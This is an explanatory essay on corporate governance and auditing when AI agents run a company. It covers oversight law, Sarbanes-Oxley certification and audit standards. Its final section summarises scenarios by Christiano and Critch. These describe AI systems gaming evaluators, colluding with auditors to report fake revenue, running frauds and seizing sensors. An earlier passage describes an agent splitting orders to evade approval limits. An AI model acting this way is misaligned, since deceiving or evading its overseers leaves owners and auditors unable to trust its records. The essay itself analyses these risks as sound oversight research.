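# Can boards, auditors and owners still check a company run by AI?

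## How a company is checked today, and what changes when AI runs it

Corporate governance is the set of arrangements by which owners, directors and managers direct a company and monitor one another. In a large company, these are mostly different people. Shareholders own the company. They put in money and receive whatever profit remains after everyone else has been paid. Managers spend the shareholders' money, so shareholders need a way to find out how they spent it. Much of company law, accounting and auditing exists for this purpose.

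These arrangements rest on a rarely stated assumption that a person with the right papers and enough time can work out what the company did, why, and who authorised it. Companies have begun to hand decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as software, email or payment systems. An AI-run firm, as the term is used here, is a company in which agents make most of the operating decisions and write most of the contracts, records and code, while people still own the company and sit on its board. It is not obvious that the assumption would hold in such a firm.

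### The chain of checks

Managers keep records of what they do. Good records provide an audit trail, which lets an outsider trace a figure or an action back to its source and its authorisation. A company keeps its records and actions in order through internal control, which consists of approvals, reconciliations, access limits and reviews. (A reconciliation compares two records that should agree, such as the cash book and the bank statement.) Larger companies also employ internal auditors, who test whether the controls work.

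The board of directors sits above the managers. It hires and fires the chief executive, approves strategy, budgets and major purchases, and monitors how the managers perform. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding code that governments last revised in 2023, advises that internal auditors have direct access to the board. Without that access, the managers being audited could decide what the board hears.

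Once a year, an outside auditor, an accounting firm independent of the company, examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. Under the OECD code, the auditor should provide reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if its size or kind would change the decision of a reasonable user of the accounts.

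The last check comes from the owners, who can sue, sell their shares, and vote on directors and often on the choice of auditor. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, and a cheap company may attract a bidder who replaces the managers.

People higher up this chain read less of the underlying material. A clerk reads the contract, the clerk's manager reads a list of contracts, the board reads a page about purchasing, and the shareholder sees one line in the annual report. People near the top rely on someone lower down to have read most of what the company signed, so removing the reader at the bottom weakens every check above, even if the board and the auditor go on as before.

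### Why those who decide should not also approve

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) gives the standard economic account of this arrangement. It divides a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), choosing among the proposals (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control.

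Fama and Jensen argue for keeping management and control in different hands because a manager who owns few shares loses little when a purchase goes wrong, and may gain from it if the supplier is a friend. If the same manager also approves the purchase and evaluates the result, the owners have almost no protection. When the roles are split, a self-serving decision needs the help, or at least the inattention, of a second person. The same idea applies to clerks. Fama and Jensen cite the auditors' rule that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

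They allow for one case where the roles can sensibly be combined. In a small firm, only one or two people may have the knowledge needed for decisions, and bringing in somebody else to approve what only they understand would be wasteful. Ownership then provides the protection, because the people who decide also hold the shares and bear the losses from their own mistakes.

An AI-run firm fits this exception badly because its agents hold no shares and bear no losses. The relevant knowledge might well be concentrated in those agents, which is an argument for letting them approve their own work. But the mutual fund is a closer match. Fama and Jensen describe it as large in assets but simple in this sense, because few people hold the relevant information. They still expected separate control there, because the fund's managers invest other people's money. By that reasoning, an AI-run firm needs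 separate decision control at least as much as an ordinary company does.

Decisions made by AI still need a second look, even if software lacks the human greed that the theory is about, but the reason for it changes. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the trouble with human agents is often motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence, as when a system meets a case unlike anything in its training. Motive may still play some part. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents pursue a task as they themselves understand it, with objectives that come from a mix of training, instructions and accumulated memory that no person fully controls or observes.

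Deciding what counts as "different hands" is harder. Two employees have separate careers and consciences. If one AI agent proposes an order and another built on the same model approves it, the two may share the same blind spots, even though the company has formally separated the steps. Kolt makes the related point that AI systems used to monitor other AI systems are open to the same risks.

### One purchase contract, followed twice

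A hypothetical manufacturer needs forty tonnes of sheet steel. The order is routine, and nobody on the board will hear of it.

| Step | Conventional firm | AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A production planner checks the stock and asks for steel | An agent forecasts demand and raises the request |
| Choice of supplier | A buyer compares quotes and knows something about each seller | An agent collects quotes and ranks them |
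| Approval | The buyer's manager reads the order, which is above the buyer's limit | Another agent tests the order against spending rules |
| Terms | A lawyer reads the unusual clauses | An agent negotiates and accepts the clauses |
| Delivery | A warehouse clerk counts the sheets and looks them over | Sensors log the weight and an agent accepts the load |
| Payment | One clerk matches order, delivery note and invoice; a colleague releases the money | An agent matches the three documents and pays |
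| Accounts | A bookkeeper enters the cost; a finance manager asks about odd totals | An agent enters the cost and writes the explanation for odd totals |

Nine people saw some part of the order in the conventional firm. In the AI-run firm, none did.

The nine may not have checked the order carefully. The manager, for example, may have approved it in ten seconds between meetings. Software can test every order against every rule and log each step it takes, so an AI-run firm might well keep more complete records than the conventional one did.

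But people in a company also know things that are not in the records. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, uses the purchase of raw materials to explain why owners give managers discretion. A rule such as "buy at the lowest price" doesn't account for doubts about quality, or rumours that a supplier is on bad terms with its workers or its regulators. People also notice what their colleagues do, which Fama and Jensen call mutual monitoring. They expected boards to draw on it, because people who work side by side easily learn things that a superior could find out only with some effort. For example, a warehouse clerk who wonders why the rusty steel always comes from the same supplier is an informal part of the control system.

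Today, an order, a delivery note and an invoice that agree are good evidence because different people wrote them for different reasons. When the company's own agents write both the order and the delivery note, agreement between those two proves less. The supplier's invoice is still independent evidence, unless the supplier's agent merely copied the order.

### From drafting to acting

Companies move from one column of that table to the other gradually. Kolt distinguishes AI "copilots", which produce content when asked, from "autopilots", which take actions towards a goal. Kourabas and Tsang (2025), in *The Board Monitoring Function*, similarly separate systems that augment a decision from systems that automate it. A slightly finer division, based on what the person still does, is more useful for checking.

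- AI drafts. It suggests a supplier or writes a contract, and nothing happens until an employee acts on the draft.
- AI acts after approval. The agent prepares the whole transaction, waits for a person to say yes, and then carries it out. In Fama and Jensen's terms the agent has taken over decision management, and people keep both parts of decision control.
- AI acts and reports afterwards. The agent signs and pays, and a person reads about it later, perhaps only in summary. Ratification of the individual decision has gone and only monitoring remains.

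A company can be at different stages for different tasks, and it can move from one stage to the next without anyone deciding that it should. An employee who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the approval is mostly a formality. An AI-run firm is at the last stage for most of its operations. Fagan sees reason to think that owners might eventually delegate monitoring to machines too, even of the big picture.

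The AI-run firm is an ordinary company with an ordinary board, except that AI does the work below the board. It needs no new law. It is still far short of the "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose, a new kind of legal entity that people would own but AI systems would run and control.

Surveys from the second half of 2026 on how far companies let AI agents make decisions give figures from 10% to nearly 90%, and most of the spread comes from the wording. In a poll for the software company SAS, nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said that agents play *some* decision-making role in their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that only 10% of companies let agents decide across several business functions without human sign-off, as reported in Sostav's *Только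 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

The most useful figures for the steel order come from the accounting firm EY's (2026) survey of 1,754 senior leaders, conducted in July and August at organisations that already use agents. Of these organisations, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Some of what the right-hand column describes is therefore already happening. Approval is also part of decision control, which Fama and Jensen wanted to keep separate from proposing and carrying out decisions.

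Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a higher figure, from a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. I would read this figure cautiously if it were the only evidence, because it covers older process-automation software as well as agents and combines two rather different levels of autonomy in one answer.

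Large firms are moving up the stages quickly, and smaller ones slowly. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports McKinsey's finding that about 40% of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more were deploying agents at scale in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share was 22%, almost unchanged. In a Deloitte survey of 501 business leaders, which News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) summarises, only 16% said their processes were ready to run with little or no human involvement, but 61% believed that most of their processes would run that way by 2030.

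All these figures are self-reported, and most come from firms that sell AI or advice about it. None measures what share of a company's decisions its AI agents make, so the figures cannot show whether any firm is run by AI. Fagan writes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, and the surveys contain no evidence against this.

### Four obstacles to checking

Saying that people "can't keep up" with AI runs together several problems with different remedies.

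An AI-run firm can produce too many items for people to check. Suppose it signs 10,000 contracts a day and a competent person needs 20 minutes to read one. That is about 3,333 hours of reading a day, enough to occupy about 417 full-time reviewers working eight hours each without breaks. If the agents work seven days a week and the reviewers five, the number rises to about 583. A large company could pay for this, but the expense might defeat the purpose of using agents. Cutting the reading time to two minutes would reduce the 417 reviewers to 42, but a two-minute reading is a different and weaker check. The usual solution is to examine only a sample.

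An AI can act so quickly that the harm is done before anyone looks. At the same rate of 10,000 contracts a day, an agent that misplaces a decimal point in a price list at six in the evening will have signed about 6,250 contracts by nine the next morning. Hiring more morning reviewers would not prevent those contracts, but a spending cap, a compulsory delay or an automatic stop might.

Unintelligibility means that the checker has the item and the time to review it but cannot judge it. For example, an agent might pick the more expensive of two steel suppliers based on a forecast that combines thousands of variables. The reviewer can read the whole contract and still not know whether the choice was good. Owners already face this problem when they hire specialists for knowledge they lack themselves. Kolt thinks AI agents make it worse, and cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price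 on the circularity of asking humans to supervise systems meant to outperform them.

Concealment means that the record is designed to mislead. An agent that must seek approval for orders above $50,000 might split a $90,000 order in two and enter a plausible reason for each half. People have long done this too, and the OECD code warns against splitting transactions to avoid disclosure. Arbel and colleagues expect that competent agents which can advance their goals by harmful means will sometimes do so without asking or telling anyone. Reading the same records more closely would not help much. The checker needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a bank's confirmation or a count of the steel.

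These obstacles can occur together, and a large volume of material makes things easier to conceal. They differ in whether the checker knows that something is wrong. A reviewer who has 9,000 unread contracts or can't understand a forecast knows there is a problem, while one deceived by a false record thinks everything is in order.

### Reading the operations or judging the results

The checks described so far involve reading contracts, approvals and entries to see whether each was proper. Owners can also judge results without reading any of these records. They look at profit, cash and the share price, and replace the managers if these disappoint. Fama and Jensen treat the stock market as an outside monitor of this kind, because share prices reflect what a company's internal decisions imply for its present and future cash flows. Mutual fund investors can respond more bluntly, by withdrawing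 their money.

Judging the company by its results is an attractive answer to these obstacles. The number of results to check doesn't grow with the number of contracts, and an owner doesn't need to understand a forecast to see that the company bought steel cheaply for five years running. Shareholders in conventional companies already judge them mostly by results.

Owners who judge a company by its profit still depend on the reading that other people have done. Profit is calculated from the company's records, so if agents write the records, the owners are still trusting the agents. Results can also be slow to show a bad decision. Suppose an agent gets cheap steel by accepting a clause that exposes the company to a ruinous claim, with a 2% chance of the claim arising in any year. The savings appear every quarter. The chance of ten years passing without a claim is 0.98 to the tenth power, or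 about 82%, and during that time the agent looks like an excellent buyer. Profit also doesn't show how the company earned it, since money saved through a bribe looks the same in the total as money saved through hard bargaining.

Some results can be confirmed without relying on the company's own records. The bank can confirm the balance, customers can confirm what they owe, and steel can be weighed. The case for an AI-run firm that people can still check depends largely on whether owners could rely on a limited set of such facts and stop reading most of the company's records.

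## What law and auditing standards require

Directors, managers, auditors and owners each have a limited job in overseeing a company, and no American law requires anyone to read every contract it signs. AI agents would make some of these jobs much harder and hardly affect others. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties and their owners' rights. Federal law governs the accounts of publicly traded companies.

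### The directors' oversight duty

In the 1990s federal prosecutors charged Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees, with paying doctors to send it patients. The affair cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery found the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing (*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 1996). But he used the case to describe what lawyers now call the oversight duty, or Caremark duty.

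In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors needn't set up a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Allen thought directors could no longer wait for suspicion, and had to try in good faith to make sure the company had a reporting system that gave them timely and accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the level of detail to their business judgment and accepted that even a well-designed system would miss some violations. Directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a system.

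Allen wrote that nobody could expect directors of a large firm to have detailed information about all of its operations, so the volume of operations alone doesn't put a board in breach.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank whose employees had broken anti-money-laundering rules, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and described two ways to breach it. Directors may utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated such a breach as disloyalty, and Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

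Such claims rarely succeeded until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had infected customers, and three people died. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, the shareholder who sued alleged that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the preceding year and that the board's minutes never mentioned them. Managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to include food safety. According to a summary on JD Supra, the court held that such discretionary reporting was not enough where compliance was "essential and mission critical".

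*Marchand* is the most useful of these cases for an AI-run firm. An agent that decides which problems to report to the board is in much the same position as Blue Bell's managers were. To be safe, a board would list the subjects that must reach it every time, however the agent rates their importance, and would have someone the agent does not control confirm that nothing was missing.

In a 2023 case against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must watch for trouble in their own areas and pass warnings up. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), this means that the heads of technology, risk and compliance must make sure credible warnings about an AI system reach the board, but don't have to guarantee that the system works. An AI agent owes no such duty, so a firm that replaces officers with agents loses people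 who had a personal legal reason to report bad news.

Some lawyers draw broad conclusions from these cases. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, treats the decision to deploy or build AI as a Caremark event. That may be good advice to a board, but it is an unreliable prediction of liability. An article on Mondaq points out that regulation gives directors no baseline for adequate oversight of AI, whereas the rules on matters such as audit committees are specific. Few oversight claims progress far in court anyway. Shiman suggests on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, which reached trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first involving a public company's director to do so.

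### Citigroup, and a board that cannot follow its own reports

Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for breaching their oversight duty after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. They argued that the directors had ignored clear warnings, mostly public news about failing lenders and falling credit ratings. Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims before trial (*In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, 2009).

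Chandler distinguished the Citigroup case from earlier oversight cases, in which employees had broken the law. Citigroup's shareholders were complaining about investments that turned out badly. Delaware courts review business decisions under the business judgment rule, which means they examine how directors reached a decision, not whether it was right. Chandler kept to this rule because people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, and because directors might avoid the risks that earn companies their returns if they had to pay for the losses. Citigroup's charter also excused its directors from damages for carelessness, so the shareholders had to show bad faith.

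He left open the possibility that directors could still be liable if they consciously disregarded an obligation to inform themselves about the business and its risks. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), a comment by a firm that had defended the case, called the decision both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business risk.

Suppose the directors of an AI-run firm receive a monthly report on its agents' pricing decisions and can't judge it. If they believe in good faith, but wrongly, that the system is adequate, they are almost certainly safe from liability. Allen quoted an earlier judge's remark that directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors. Hiring an independent expert to test the system would make them safer still. If they know they don't understand the report and carry on anyway, a shareholder could argue that they have consciously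 failed to monitor. That claim would be far stronger if the agents had fixed prices illegally than if they had set them too low.

Matera, also writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), observes that directors can't consciously disregard a warning their monitoring system never gave. He would look instead at how they treated the system, since its blind spots may explain the missing warning. Kahl makes the related argument that directors may delegate operations but remain responsible for the criteria by which the company sets priorities and supervises its actions.

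These rules give directors an incentive not to commission tests of their company's AI agents, because a bad result would be a warning that they could be liable for ignoring. *Marchand* weakens this incentive for critical legal risks such as food safety, but *Citigroup* leaves it almost intact for ordinary business risk. Owners of an AI-run firm could lose a great deal of money through decisions that nobody understood and have no claim against anyone.

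### What managers sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign every quarterly and annual report personally. They certify that:

- they have reviewed the report and, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly;
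- they are responsible for internal control, have designed it so that others in the company tell them about material matters, and have evaluated whether it works;
- they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in internal control.

Section 404 also requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting in an annual report. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give its own opinion on that control.

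Neither section requires the officers to understand how every figure was produced. The first certification is limited to what they know, and federal law defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. Officers of large companies already sign for thousands of entries they have never seen, because they trust the people and controls beneath them. Sampath (2026) argues that this basis for signing weakens unnoticed when a model produces the figures, because the officers may no longer be relying on anyone who can account for them.

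Management needs a recognised framework for assessing internal control. Most American companies use COSO's, which comes from a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to AI systems that produce text, code or decisions. It is guidance, not law, but auditors and managers are likely to treat it as a reference for good practice.

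COSO advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. Every tool, it says, should have a named owner with the authority to change it. Whoever can alter an agent's settings should not also approve its output, which applies Fama and Jensen's separation of roles to software. In important areas, the company should log the prompts, outputs, model version and settings. In one of COSO's examples, an agent posts a reconciliation by itself only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold, and sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold.

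How much evidence a company needs to keep about an AI system depends largely on whether management relies on it. COSO gives the example of a system that matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after seeing only the system's output, the company is relying on AI and needs full evidence of how the system was working. If an employee redoes the matching, on all the items or on a sample, the company isn't relying on AI in this sense and can keep less evidence. An AI-run firm would rely on AI nearly everywhere.

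COSO also describes a case in which AI recorded expected costs based on past invoices. One supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and the system stopped recording the monthly cost. The accounting team found the error at the end of the month, when it compared totals with what it expected. The team needed an expectation that came from outside the system to do this, but it didn't need to read individual entries.

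Accounting firms give similar advice. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), written for the accounting firm Crowe, recommends that a person approve AI output before use wherever it involves high judgment or a material effect on the accounts, including manual journal entries and fair value estimates. It recommends letting AI run within set rules only for objective tasks that are easy to verify. It also reports that agents which people supervise only by exception are not yet widely used in financial processes, because it is harder to say who owns them. A company that followed this advice could automate much of its bookkeeping, but AI would not run the parts of the accounts that involve the most judgment.

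### What auditors must obtain

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditing public companies. Under its standard on evidence, AS 1105, auditors need enough relevant and reliable evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Internal information is more reliable when the company's controls over it work, but asking people at the company is never enough by itself.

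Under the rules, auditors may test a sample rather than every item. The PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, distinguishes two risks in doing so. Sampling risk is the chance that the chosen items don't represent the whole. Non-sampling risk includes the chance that the auditor examines a faulty item and doesn't recognise the fault. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but doesn't help an auditor who can't understand the items or is looking at false records.

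Another standard, AS 2201, covers the audit of internal control. Auditors must test whether each important control is well designed and works in practice. They often do a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts and questioning the employees who handled it. In the conventional firm, the auditor could ask the buyer, the warehouse clerk and the bookkeeper about the steel order. In the AI-run firm, the auditor could read logs and question whoever owns the agents, but that person never saw the order.

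The PCAOB amended its rules in 2024 to address auditors' use of data analysis. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the first year covered is 2026. Auditors can now analyse whole sets of electronic records, for example by matching every order, delivery note and invoice, where they once tested a few dozen. Under the amendments, an auditor who uses set criteria to pick out unusual items must consider whether those items reveal a misstatement or a failed control. A test that serves two purposes must meet the requirements of each.

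The amendments also cover outside information that arrives through the company's systems, such as an electronic bank statement or supplier's invoice. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received and processed it, then test either the information or the controls over it. This is particularly relevant to an AI-run firm, where an agent might handle the bank's file before the auditor sees it.

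Full matching works well for handling volume but much less well for detecting concealment, because documents that agents have made to agree will pass. The amendments contain no separate rules for companies whose agents write most of the records, so their auditors would have to apply the general rules.

### Do AI agents break the assumptions behind certification?

Several writers argue that Sarbanes-Oxley can't work as Congress intended once AI agents take part in financial reporting. Compliance Week's *SOX was built for humans. AI doesn't fit that model* argues that the law relies on being able to identify a person, question them and hold them accountable. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* adds that companies have counted on software to behave predictably and to change only through planned releases.

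Li sets out the argument most systematically, in a paper with two versions on the research repository Zenodo. In one version, Li argues that Sections 302 and 404 assume that people design and operate the controls and can be identified, that controls are repeatable, and that outsiders can observe them. Li concludes that a chief executive can't meaningfully evaluate processes whose logic is neither transparent nor reproducible. The other version is more careful, and the wording of the rules supports it better. In it, Li drops the claim about repeatable controls, refers instead to audit evidence that somebody can reconstruct, and concludes only that the certification "may be attenuated".

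**Identifiable operators.** The rules refer to people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that the board, management and "other personnel" carry out. AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. But companies have used automated controls for decades, and auditors accept them after testing the software and checking who can change it. A company can also name an owner for every AI agent, as COSO advises.

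Naming an owner settles who is responsible, but not whether that person is competent to judge the agent's work. An owner who can't tell good output from bad should fail the competence test, at least where the owner's review is the control. Section 302 also has a gap, because it requires officers to disclose fraud by managers and certain employees, however small, and an agent is neither. If an agent falsified records without any employee's involvement, the officers would have to report it as a weakness in control, provided the weakness was significant enough.

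**Repeatable controls.** Neither Section 302 nor Section 404 requires a control to give the same answer every time. Human reviewers don't, so auditors test their work repeatedly. Under AS 2201, auditors can test ordinary software less. If an automated control worked last year and they can establish that nobody has changed it, they may rely on it without repeating all the tests. An agent may not qualify if its output varies or its supplier updates the model. Auditors would then need to test it more like they test a person's work, and decide how many errors are acceptable. COSO expects that the definition of a control failure may have to change from pass or fail to a set of tolerances.

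Federal law requires public companies to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Management must also keep evidence that supports its assessment of internal control. A company can meet much of these requirements by having its AI agents log what they do. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that the audit trail weakens when several agents share an account, but a company can fix that by giving each agent its own.

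For most transactions, the rules require a record of what happened, not an explanation of why it was a good idea. An auditor doesn't need to know why the agent preferred one steel supplier to another, unless the reason affects the accounts or points to fraud. But if an agent predicts that customers will fail to pay 3% of what they owe, that prediction goes directly into the accounts. Under the PCAOB's standard on estimates, AS 2501, the auditor must evaluate whether the company has a reasonable basis for its significant assumptions, and the model's output alone is not one. The auditor could compare earlier predictions with what customers actually paid, or make an independent estimate, but would find it hard to accept a model with no track record and no intelligible reasoning.

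Separation of duties may be a more serious problem than any of these three. The rules describe it by roles and access rights, so a firm could formally comply by dividing the duties among five agents that run on the same model. KPMG warns that such agents would share the model's flaws. COSO suggests checking outputs with independent models, but this helps only to the extent that those models fail in different ways.

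### What owners may inspect

Shareholders with a proper purpose can demand to see a Delaware company's books and records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. If that purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, they also need some credible basis for suspecting it. Marchand used this right against Blue Bell, and omissions from the board's minutes became central to his case.

Before 2025, Delaware courts had some freedom to decide which records a shareholder needed. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an investor in the software company Palantir to obtain emails, because the company had conducted relevant business informally. In March 2025 Delaware amended the law to define "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents. The list includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials the board received in connection with its actions, annual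 financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. Shareholders must describe the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get records outside the list, they generally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a company has failed to keep certain core documents, such as minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

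An agent's logs and prompts are not on that list. In a case like *Marchand*, the shareholder has to show that warnings existed inside the company and that the board never received them. The minutes can still show that the board heard nothing, but in an AI-run firm the warnings themselves would probably be in the agents' logs, which the shareholder can't easily get without already knowing what is in them. The amendment, which was not about AI, narrows owners' access to operating records just as those records become the main evidence of what a company did.

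### Audits of AI developers are something else

Illinois SB 315, California AB 1405 and the White House accord of September 2026 concern outside checks on AI systems and their developers, not audits of companies run by AI. An auditor of an AI system might examine whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, or whether its developer follows its own safety procedures. The auditor of an AI-run firm has to find out whether the steel arrived and whether the accounts show its cost correctly.

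Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies the oversight duty to directors of companies that build self-improving AI. It argues that a company that skips monitoring to save money has made a deliberate choice, which makes bad faith easier to establish. The same argument could be made about an AI-run firm that employs no reviewers in order to save money. But Allen left the level of detail in a reporting system to the directors' judgment, and cost is a normal part of that judgment. The argument would therefore need evidence that the directors knew their monitoring was inadequate.

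A certificate from an agent's developer has limited value for the company that buys the agent. KPMG says such certificates can help a company assess its risks but generally don't address the risks in its own financial reporting processes. Companies that outsource work such as payroll usually get a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the supplier's controls relevant to its customers' accounts. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents built into the supplier's software, and that the customer's staff may increasingly have to operate the missing controls themselves.

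## Scenarios in which the checkers lose track

No company is yet automated enough to show whether these rules would work in an AI-run firm. Much of the thinking about such firms comes from scenarios, which are stories about how companies and markets might develop if AI did most of the work. A scenario shows how something could happen, not how likely it is. A detailed story can seem more plausible than a vague one, although every added event makes it less probable. Scenarios are still useful as arguments because their writers have to decide when and why people stop being able to check. Some of these stories end in human extinction, but the earlier parts are more relevant to boards and auditors.

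### A factory with no revenue

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published "Another (outer) alignment failure story" in April 2021. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. In an outer alignment failure, the system pursues the goal its developers trained it on, but that goal is a poor substitute for what they wanted. The AI systems in Christiano's story try to make things look good to whoever evaluates them, and they have no hidden goals beyond that.

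At first, AI runs factories and warehouses, and automated funds invest using forecasts and audits from other AI systems. People can still follow what is happening. Then factory designs become so intricate that nobody can judge how they trade cost against robustness, and the case for an investment depends on strange predictions about the economy over the next six months. So people rely on results instead. They can see that companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, and their own account balances are rising.

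People rely on these results because they can't understand the operations, but some of the results are false. AI advisers put their clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and many clients lose heavily before regulators close it. A factory and the auditors who value its output collude to report an excellent fourth quarter when there was no revenue.

At this stage the problem is fairly easy to fix. When somebody corrects an audit, developers train the AI on the corrected figures and penalise it heavily. They also penalise fraud that comes to light much later, so the systems learn to account for what people will eventually find out, not just for this quarter's report. People also audit the auditors and monitor their offices and email for signs of threats.

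A real company might benefit from copying some of this. But developers can only penalise fraud that people discover, so the training doesn't discourage fraud they would never find. Early in the story this hardly matters, because people understand the business well enough to find most frauds eventually.

In one scenario, losing track matters much more once automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. By then machines have built the sensors and the networks that carry their readings, and chief executives sound well informed only because AI assistants write their talking points. Someone who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system, which was rewarded in training for keeping trouble out of the reports. Sceptical AI auditors are available, but they always claim to have found a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms people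 understand. Inspectors can take the factory apart and trace a component along the supply chain without learning what the component is for. Eventually machines seize the sensors, and people lose control without any report having warned them.

Christiano did not expect the story to come true. He wrote that alignment was harder in it than he expected, society was more competent and the outcome was worse, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. These percentiles are not the probability of the story, and multiplying them wouldn't give it either, because a hard alignment problem makes a bad outcome more likely. The story also assumes that the economy goes from slightly strange to incomprehensible in about three years. Christiano's guess was three to thirty years, and he thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have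 time to solve the problems.

He also doubted that society would be so orderly. In a messier version, AI systems commit widespread fraud much earlier, and the institutions that should correct it break down. Auditors would probably encounter that version first.

One reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the machines' plan. Christiano replied that if people could understand such a warning, they would train AI systems to give it. His ending therefore requires plans that don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch, which he counted among the story's more pessimistic assumptions. Ordinary accounting fraud is usually easier to expose. An AI auditor that noticed a factory had no revenue could give a person a list of its supposed customers to telephone. Experiments could test whether AI auditors would do this reliably.

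### Competition and the production web

A week before Christiano's story appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that no single company, government or AI system is in charge. In his scenario, software studies a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry. The most automated companies close deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another in what Critch calls a production web. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers.

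The audit trail disappears for a commercial reason. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators who audit them learn little because there are no payments in ordinary money to follow. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". It is hard to bring a legal case either, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and these companies sell people plenty of good, cheap products. (A shareholder's claim against the directors wouldn't depend on consumer prices, though it would face the difficulties described in the previous section.)

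The switch to digital currency is the least convincing step. A digital payment system can record every transfer, and American public companies must keep accurate records whatever currency they use. In another version, Critch avoids this problem by letting some of the banks automate too. Regulators then demand more detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and these countries' economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The records exist in this version, but governments have a strong reason not to press the companies too hard to explain them.

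Critch varies the story in other ways to show that the result doesn't depend on who takes which step. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, automated organisations have made deals with almost every major company by day 150. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Likewise, a cautious board can slow its own company, but its customers may go to a company with a less cautious board.

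A reader who admired the post was not convinced by this assumption of efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. McKinsey's 2026 figures partly support this view, since smaller companies have hardly increased their use of agents in the past year.

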